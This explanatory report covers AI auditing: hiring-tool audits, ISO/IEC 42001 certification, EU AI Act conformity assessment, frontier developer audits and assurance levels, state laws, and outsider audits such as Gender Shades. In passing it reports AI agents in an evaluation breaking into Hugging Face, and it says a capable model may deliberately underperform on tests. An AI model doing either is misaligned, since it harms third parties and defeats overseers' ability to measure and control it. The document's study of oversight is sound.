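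The example shows why access matters, since the auditor could not have found the old data from the quotes alone. It also departs from the financial model, because an auditor who designs the repair and later checks it is judging her own work. This is one reason financial regulators restrict the other services auditors may sell to their clients. Lam and colleagues list a similar rule among possible safeguards for AI. It would be safer for the auditor to report the fault and leave the company to plan the repair.

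Farley and Lansang envision an overseer like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The board registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and publishes reports on their shortcomings. A common shortcoming is gathering too little evidence. A similar body for AI could keep the general requirement of sufficient evidence and revise what it expects as the technology changes.

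Companies must also be willing to submit to an audit they might fail. Farley and Lansang suggest a safe harbour that would protect a company that fails from liability for a limited period while it repairs the system. This would give companies a reason to show auditors everything. But people harmed by the system would have to wait for compensation, and might lose it, depending on how legislators wrote the rule.

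Farley and Lansang expect a "virtuous cycle" in which trusted audits raise public demand for audited systems, and that demand leads more companies to seek audits. They have no data from AI to support this prediction. They also see a legal obstacle in the United States. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers, so Congress would have to define the new overseer's authority in some detail.

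The chain of oversight also has to stop somewhere. Lam and colleagues borrow the term "regress of mistrust" from Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, to describe how people who distrust companies send in auditors, then come to distrust the auditors and send in someone to check them. A public overseer does not end this regress, but voters and courts have ways to hold it to account that they lack with a private audit firm.

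### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate without waiting for a new profession to develop. Since December 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 has set criteria for an organisation's AI management system, and an outside certification body can confirm that the organisation meets them. The certificate's stated scope may be the whole company or only part of it, so a buyer should check that it includes the product on sale.

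Within that scope, the organisation must assess the risks of its AI and consider the effects on people. The standard lists 38 controls, covering areas such as data quality, staff roles and the information given to users. The organisation records which controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. It also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and the certifier checks that these criteria exist and that staff apply them.

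Certifiers must also follow standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from selling advice on those systems. It requires an initial audit in two stages, the first to check whether the organisation is ready and the second to check whether its management system works in practice. The certifier then returns at least once a year, and the organisation must renew its certificate every three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. For example, their staff must know enough about AI to judge whether a risk assessment makes sense.

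These rules make the certificate more trustworthy, but it still covers the company's procedures, not how its tool ranks applicants. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product conforms. A buyer who wants evidence about the model needs test results and a criterion to compare them with.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

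The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be checked against fixed criteria before they are sold or used. This check, called a conformity assessment, is meant to show that a product meets legal or technical requirements. The provider is responsible for it, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must also have a quality management system.

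The Act's high-risk systems fall into two groups: sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Who carries out the assessment depends on the group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set new dates for both groups.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
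|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, including hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The provider may do so if it has applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, an outside body must. | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires. If that law lets manufacturers who follow standards assess themselves, they must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. | 2 August 2028 |

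The outside bodies are called notified bodies because national authorities approve them and notify the Commission. A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand further tests, see the training data and, if all other checks are insufficient, ask for access to the trained model. A provider that assesses itself checks its own quality management system, compares the documentation with the requirements and confirms that it built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the European sign of conformity.

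The maker of a hiring tool therefore assesses its own product. Lam and colleagues cite Mökander and co-authors' argument that conformity assessment is a kind of audit. This is convincing when a notified body does the assessment, but much less so when the provider does, since the Act does not require the staff who check a system to be separate from those who built it. The Act's preamble gives as one reason for limiting outside assessment, at least at first, that existing certifiers' experience is in product safety. Regulators can still investigate and fine a provider after the tool is on sale.

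The 2026 amendment also makes the EU's AI Office responsible for some outside assessments. The office supervises most systems whose provider also built the general-purpose model they run on, and systems built into very large online platforms. If one of these needs an outside assessment, the office assigns the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

Providers depend heavily on harmonised standards, which have been central to EU product law since the "New Approach" of 1985, as the European Commission told the European Ombudsman. The Commission reviews the substance of each AI standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Following a cited standard gives providers a legal benefit called the presumption of conformity, which extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, according to the Commission's request to the standards bodies.

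The first standard, which covers providers' quality management systems, arrived late. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by two European standards bodies, introduced it in July 2026. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A hiring company that follows EN 18286 can presume that its management procedures comply. This presumption does not cover the tool's accuracy or its training data, which need other standards.

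ISO/IEC 42001 could not fill this role. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office noted the standard's mismatch with the Act in May 2024. A company may therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still have to show separately that its quality management system meets the Act.

Delays in the standards led to delays in the law. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, by 16 months and those for products by a year, citing the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It also moved AI in machinery to machinery law, which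 is to have matching requirements by August 2028.

If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but tools sold only to private employers have no such deadline. Some applicants could therefore face an unassessed tool for years after the rules begin to apply. Frequent updates may shorten that period, depending on which changes regulators consider significant.

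### A fixed procedure without a fixed limit

Critics object that a standard can set the procedure for finding harm but leave open how much harm is acceptable. The schemes described above support this objection. In the criterion audit, a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 can pass if the auditor accepts the company's reasons. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides which risks are acceptable. The EU AI Act requires that the risk remaining after safeguards be "judged to be acceptable" and that accuracy reach an "appropriate" level. For a hiring tool, the provider makes both judgements first.

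Lam and colleagues accept much of this criticism. A criterion audit depends on the law behind it, and New York's law does not require a tool to pass its audit or an employer to reduce any bias the audit finds. They also see a dilemma for legislators. If the requirements are too broad, an auditor can't use them to force a change, but if they are too narrow, she only checks compliance while harm continues in areas they don't cover. The people who write the standards may also come from the companies that must meet them, which makes strict limits less likely.

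Supporters reply that a shared procedure is valuable even without a limit, because it makes audits comparable. If two auditors use the same definition of "selected" and the same groups of applicants, an employer can compare one tool's ratio of 0.7 with another's 0.9. Otherwise, the difference may come from the auditors' definitions rather than the tools. Comparable figures would also help legislators set a limit later, because they could see what existing tools achieve.

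A shared procedure also makes auditors accountable. HireVue's critics could say that ORCAA's audit was too narrow, but they could not point to a rule about scope that it had broken. Under a professional standard, an overseer could name the step an auditor skipped and discipline her for it. This accountability is probably the strongest part of the case for fixed criteria, but it depends on an overseer with the power to act, and Lam and colleagues say that the institutions around AI auditing are not yet fully developed.

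The comparison with finance supports this reply only up to a point. Accountants also confirm that the figures are fair without deciding how much profit is enough, but investors who think the profit is too small can sell their shares. A job applicant has no such choice, because the employer picks the tool and the applicant may not know it exists. Someone else therefore has to decide how much disadvantage is too much, and if legislators don't, the company and its auditor will.

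## The case for auditing the developers of the most capable AI

An auditor can count the people a hiring tool selects, but a general-purpose model has no single outcome to count, because customers use it for tasks as different as writing software and asking about chest pains. Its developer may also already be running a stronger version that no customer has seen. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the companies that build such models. They call this frontier AI auditing, and define a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is at most a year behind the best.

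The proposal appeared in January 2026 with 48 listed authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim in it. Some work at organisations that test AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could get more work if audits became more common.

### What the auditors would check

The auditor has two tasks. The first is to verify what the developer says about safety and security. Suppose a developer says that only twelve employees can copy its model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run the model. The auditor checks this claim against the access records. The second task is to judge whether twelve is few enough, by comparing the company's practice with its own security policy, any regulation that applies and the best practice in the industry. The last two comparisons are needed because the company's own policy may demand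 too little.

Both tasks require information that the public does not have. When developers publish test results, they rarely disclose the exact test conditions or whether they softened or withheld bad results. Some developers let outsiders see more under individual contracts, but the terms are rarely public, and the developer can influence when the outsiders work, what they examine and what they publish.

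Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details, such as how a safeguard works, would help people get around it, and others mean little to non-specialists. Brundage and colleagues also expect public information to become less useful, because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test. They propose letting an independent expert see the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as auditors do with company accounts.

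The audits would cover four categories of risk. The first is intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model to carry out a cyberattack. The second is unintended behaviour, which includes ordinary errors and a system pursuing the wrong goal. The third is information security, which covers the theft of a model or of users' data. The fourth is emergent social phenomena, which include addiction to AI and cases in which a chatbot makes self-harm easier. This last category is the hardest to audit because the harm builds up over many conversations, even when no single answer breaks a rule.

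### Why the company and not only the model

Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model might refuse every request for help with hacking, but if the developer guards the weights badly, a thief can copy them and train the refusals away. Tests of the model would not reveal the poor security. The auditor has to examine the company's software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because the risk comes from all three together.

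A developer can also cause harm with a system it has never released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation that METR published in August. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products would have had no reason to look at that evaluation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that months earlier, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models. An auditor could find such a warning in emails and interviews, but not in a model's answers.

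Managers who want to release a product on time have a reason to hurry the safety team or narrow what it tests. Brundage and colleagues think an outside auditor can resist this pressure better than an employee can. An auditor who works for several developers can also tell one of them about a safeguard that works well at another, or notice a weakness they all share.

They cite the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as evidence that outside checks help. Both tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is better evidence than most of the literature on audits provides, because the testing led developers to change their products. But both are government bodies and they were testing models, so their results don't show that a private firm could find faults in a developer's management,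 or that the developer would correct them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spends a week testing a model should not claim as much as one who spends months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much the auditor checked and how much she took on trust. For example, an auditor might be assessing a company's claim that no employee uses a new model until a safety team has tested whether it helps with cyberattacks.

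AAL-1 matches the best outside assessments at the time of the proposal. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of one particular system. She might test the new model herself and report how much it helps an attacker, but she would have to take the company's word that employees were using this same model and that the safety team had tested it first.

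At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. She could interview the safety team and compare when it tested the model with when other staff got access. Her conclusion would then cover the company's practice as well as the model, but it would still depend on the company having shown her complete records.

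An AAL-3 auditor would assume less and examine the company's systems, processes and risks more fully. For instance, she might study how the company had divided its computing power, to check whether it had trained a model that nobody mentioned in the interviews.

At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out deception by the company on anything that mattered to her conclusion. She would need evidence that the company could not have forged, because even its computing records might be false. This is more than financial auditors offer, even when they give reasonable assurance.

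Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI in general should start at AAL-1 and the leading developers should soon move up to AAL-2. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. The audits they recommend for now can therefore catch mistakes and careless claims but would not reliably expose a developer that set out to deceive.

Buyers could easily misread the scale because a level, like the degrees of assurance in finance, is separate from the verdict. A developer could fail an AAL-2 audit while a less careful rival passes an AAL-1 audit.

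### What developers had promised by late 2025

An auditor who checks a developer against its own policy usually begins with its frontier safety framework, which explains how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Twelve developers published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

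The frameworks contained few promises about audits. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. Anthropic had committed to an outside review, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. Such a review could confirm that Anthropic had run every test its policy required without considering whether the results justified releasing the model. METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report went further by assessing the company's conclusion that the risk was low.

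The wording of the frameworks would also make them difficult to audit. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a company says only that it may consider a pause, an auditor cannot treat its never pausing as a breach. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaching its own framework.

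Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account. The scores assess a company's written framework, not its conduct, and depend partly on the scorers' judgement. They also measure AI companies against industries with decades more practice. Because developers revise their frameworks, the scores describe them only as they stood in 2025. Some revisions had weakened earlier promises without a clear explanation, so an auditor should state which version she used.

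One result supports the use of best practice as a criterion. A company that adopted the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. An auditor could therefore ask much more of most developers without demanding anything that all of them had declined to promise. (Two of the study's authors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, are also among the authors of the auditing proposal.)

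### The White House accord

Six companies have since promised to submit to outside assessment in a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which their leaders and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes much of the text, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. White House statements from December name SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI.

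The accord contains four commitments but originally set no dates for them. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Commitment in the accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026. Have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. |
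| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026. |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. There is no date for finishing an audit. |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027. |

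Like the proposal of Brundage and colleagues, the commitments cover the company's controls and its board as well as its models. But the outside auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The auditor can therefore give a favourable answer about a weak control that works as designed. The minimum standards might prevent this, but the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls them "minimum internal standards", which suggests that the company may set these too.

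The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for her to use. That could be an advantage if she criticises the drafts, although she would later be auditing standards she had helped to write. Because the wording is "auditor or evaluator", a company could also hire a firm merely to run tests and report the scores, which would be an evaluation and not an audit.

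The accord is voluntary, and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, yet the accord relies on outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

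Six competitors have publicly made the same promise, with dates, so journalists and customers can check in January whether each has named an auditor. They will find it harder to judge what the auditor is doing, and a company could meet every December deadline without anyone completing an audit.

### Which laws require an outside audit

As of early December 2026, no US state had a law in force that required frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois had passed one, but its audits do not begin until 2028. The law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois also requires independent verification, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to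 regulate frontier AI* (2026) says neither California nor New York does.

| Measure | Outside checks on developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | A yearly independent audit | Enacted. Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028. |
| California, SB 53 | None required. Large developers must publish a safety framework. | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | None required. Developers must assess and disclose risks. | Enacted |
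| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. The code adds outside evaluators in some cases. | In force, but signing the code is voluntary. |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards for AI auditors and a state registry of them | Enacted |
| Virginia, HB 797 | A study of how to license AI auditors | Enacted |

A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also expects them to have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. This testing is the closest thing to an outside check in the rules that already apply, but it covers the model more than the company.

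The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by what a system can do, since capability is more closely related to risk. Computing power and revenue are easier to measure, but as training becomes more efficient, a company could build a very capable model and stay below the computing threshold.

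From 2028, each covered developer must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, and if the incident involves a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Every year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.

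The framework must explain how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and the protection of unreleased weights. But the Act does not set those thresholds. The auditor would therefore mainly check whether the developer keeps promises it wrote itself, and if those are as vague as the ones Stelling and colleagues scored, a favourable report will mean little. California, which does not require an audit, has a similar problem. It can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

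Under the access rules, the auditor may see everything she reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. However, the developer may make her read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor with few notes will struggle to defend her opinion later, and others will have little evidence with which to check her work.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If either office asks to see the report itself, the developer may still redact it. Brundage and colleagues would give regulators the full report in some cases. That seems wiser, because an official who sees only the public version cannot tell whether the developer redacted trade secrets or merely embarrassing findings.

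Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so a bad report may worry developers more than the fine. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies, suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. The Act could also give some force to the White House accord, because if a developer copies the accord's commitments into its framework, Illinois law will require it to keep them.

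The Act's definition of catastrophe excludes most of the fourth category of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audited. If a chatbot worsened many users' mental health over several years, the harm would not qualify because it does not come from one incident. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

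Other states are preparing for third-party auditors but do not yet require audits of frontier developers. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes the measures in California and Virginia. California officials will convene working groups to set standards, and anyone who wants to sell or conduct an AI audit there will have to register first. Virginia's legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules on outside assessment, but none had become law by early December 2026.

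### Cost, secrecy, scarce auditors and immature methods

Brundage and colleagues accept that audits are expensive and that higher levels of assurance cost more. AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 hours without any technical tests, so an AAL-2 audit of a frontier developer would probably take much longer. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost but not remove it, and want companies to save the deepest audits for the systems that most need them.

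They also argue that audits benefit developers. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can describe their products as safe, and customers cannot tell which claim is true. An audit would let the careful developer prove its claim and win business from governments, banks and others that need proof. Insurers, some of whom now exclude harm from AI, could use the findings to price cover. This argument is plausible, but it rests on experience in other industries and holds only if customers check what an audit covered and found. If audits remain optional, the developers that pay for them may also lose time to rivals that don't. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is a strong argument for making audits compulsory.

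Secrecy is a more serious objection to auditing AI than to auditing most products. A competitor who learned how a developer trains its models could copy the method, and a spy who obtained the weights could run the model. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read documents on site under a confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider may see, but the auditor would have to trust the summary. If the developer supplied the AI that wrote it, she would be relying on the company she was auditing.

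Qualified auditors are also scarce. An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand AI evaluation, security, safety and corporate governance, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia when no single firm has all these skills. They also propose graded accreditation, legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, and a body to oversee auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

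These institutions will take years to build, but the six signatories of the accord have promised to hire auditors within weeks. Brundage and colleagues also propose a waiting period before people move between developers and audit firms, which would shrink the supply of auditors for a time by keeping out some of those who know the systems best. The waiting period is still worth having, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. An auditor also has a reason to be lenient when the developer pays her, and Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways to fund audits.

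The hardest objection to answer is that the methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the main risks or how they might arise. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor may follow a good procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion because the test it relied on was poor.

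Brundage and colleagues largely agree. They call for research and early trials to make the two highest levels possible, and in the meantime the levels at least show readers how much an auditor has left unchecked. They would also let auditors choose their own measures, so that a developer could not restrict them to tests it knew it would pass. This part of the reply is convincing for many questions about management. An auditor needs no new science to find out whether a safety team can stop a release, or whether anyone answered its last warning. But the auditor depends on the same uncertain tests as the developer for questions about what a model might do in an unfamiliar situation.

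To deal with rapid change, they propose that every finding state its assumptions and expire when any of them stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance, at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor the parts of a system that change daily. If a developer retrained its model a week after the audit, for example, the finding about the old version would lapse. But at the levels of assurance available today, the auditor will often rely on the developer to report the retraining.

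## The case for audits by outsiders the company did not hire

The auditors of a frontier developer would see more of its work than any other outsider, but the developer would choose and pay them. Much of what the public knows about harmful algorithms came from people the companies had not hired. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits journalists, academics, campaigners and others with findings on hiring, criminal justice and child welfare that led to lawsuits, hearings in Congress and redesigned products. Supporters of adversarial audits conclude that these audits matter most, because the auditor chooses the question and has no obligations to the company.

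The choice of audit question matters because a company tends to ask what its customers want to know. For example, a maker of policing software listens to the police who buy it, but residents of the streets they patrol may have different concerns.

### Five ways to audit from outside

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) begins with SABRE, an American Airlines computer system that let travel agents book flights on many airlines. The airline's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and adjusted the ranking so that this flight was often American's own, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The company's president told Congress that it had built the system to favour its own flights, so an auditor who checked only whether SABRE worked as its owner intended would have passed it. In 1984, US regulators ordered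 such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

Sandvig and colleagues took the word "audit" from social-science experiments on discrimination, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to study housing. These experiments deceive landlords and waste the time of honest ones, but researchers accept this because the question is important. Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for auditing online platforms. Such an audit usually targets one named company instead of a whole market, so they expected companies to fight back.

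In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm. Companies seldom allow this, because they treat their code as a trade secret and publishing it would help spammers. A trusted third party could hold the code in confidence, but Sandvig and colleagues doubt that reading it would be enough. A program can discriminate without containing an explicit instruction to do so, and what it does depends on the data it receives. Even after Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what part of it did. Reading the code reveals even less about current AI models, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

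A researcher can instead ask users what a platform showed them, which doesn't disrupt the platform or break any rules. Such a survey may show that women see fewer advertisements for senior jobs than men do, but not why, since the women may have searched for different things. People also misremember, and many will not discuss their health or income with a stranger. Browser add-ons that record what appears on the screen reduce the reliance on memory, but the researcher still needs enough users from every group she compares.

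In a scraping audit, a program sends a website many requests and records the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to discover that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 tiny genres. Scraping works well for information that anyone can see. But the program doesn't behave like a customer, so the results may not show how the site treats different customers.

Sock puppet audits use software that poses as users, as the *Wall Street Journal* did with its 100 TikTok accounts. The researcher can create accounts that differ in a single trait, so if the platform treats them differently, she has good evidence that the trait is the cause. She can also study sensitive traits, such as HIV status, without asking anyone to reveal them. But she gives the platform false data, and her accounts may lack the long history that shapes what real people see.

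Sandvig and colleagues preferred a fifth design, the crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer testers carry out set tasks. Testers in several countries might run the same search and save the results. The researcher keeps much of the control of a sock puppet audit but faces less legal risk, because platforms' rules target automated use. However, a crowdsourced audit costs more, and human testers differ in ways the researcher can't control. Customers of the travel site Priceline had already run a rough version of such an audit. They shared their hotel bids on a separate website, and some concluded that the "average bid" Priceline displayed was probably false.

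Legal risk influenced this preference. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and a website's owner can define what is authorised. One of the paper's authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Sandvig and colleagues found it absurd that the law might punish a researcher for using a program to do what she could lawfully pay a person to do. They wanted an exception for audits in the public interest.

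### Gender Shades and its sequel

The best-known outside audit avoided most of these difficulties because its authors could test the products as ordinary customers. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined three services that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold them to software developers. (Gebru worked at Microsoft, so she was not a complete outsider to all three companies.)

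Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a service could score well on either while performing poorly on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and range of skin colours. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

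They ran the portraits through the services in April and May 2017. Overall, the services were right for between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces, but error rates varied much more between groups.

| Service, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
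| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and showed people of many skin types. This suggests that poorer photographs from the African parliaments did not explain it. On the South African portraits, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. The researchers could not say whether skin colour itself was the cause, because it may go along with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data, which they could not see.

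The companies received the results, without company names, in December 2017, and the names became public in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. It also tested services from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each service classified worst and best.

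| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in 2018) | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ (named in 2018) | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM (named in 2018) | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the named companies. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of these women, about the same share as Face++ and IBM had the year before.

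This comparison is suggestive but does not prove that the audit alone caused the change. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Five companies is a very small sample, and Raji and Buolamwini did not pick the two extra ones at random. They chose Amazon after learning that police used its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so it already knew about the audit. The named companies may already have been planning new versions. They were also reacting to newspaper coverage and to one another, and the comparison cannot separate these pressures from the audit. The best evidence of influence is that IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates.

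IBM's announcement also shows why an outsider's figure is useful. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

Both audits are out of date, since they tested products from 2017 and 2018, and their scope was narrow even then. A US government study in 2019 tested 189 algorithms, most of them designed to recognise individuals rather than guess their sex. Many wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. IBM tried to fix the problem by building a more varied collection of faces, but it used photographs from the website Flickr, whose users had not agreed to their use in face recognition. An auditor examining privacy would have counted that against the company.

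### Legal protection, data and a public register

*Gender Shades* was possible because anyone could buy access to the services. Other outsiders have faced legal pressure. Raji, Xu and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a letter ordering them to stop, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. The Supreme Court narrowed the anti-hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but a company can still put up a paywall or forbid testing in its terms of service.

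Raji, Xu and colleagues compared AI auditing with audits in fields such as finance, food and health care. Every scheme they surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information. Inspectors can walk into a nursing home, for example, and look at its records. The researchers call the lack of such access the most serious weakness in AI auditing, and do not accept trade secrecy as a reason for it. The US standards institute NIST already tests face recognition software through an interface that keeps the model hidden.

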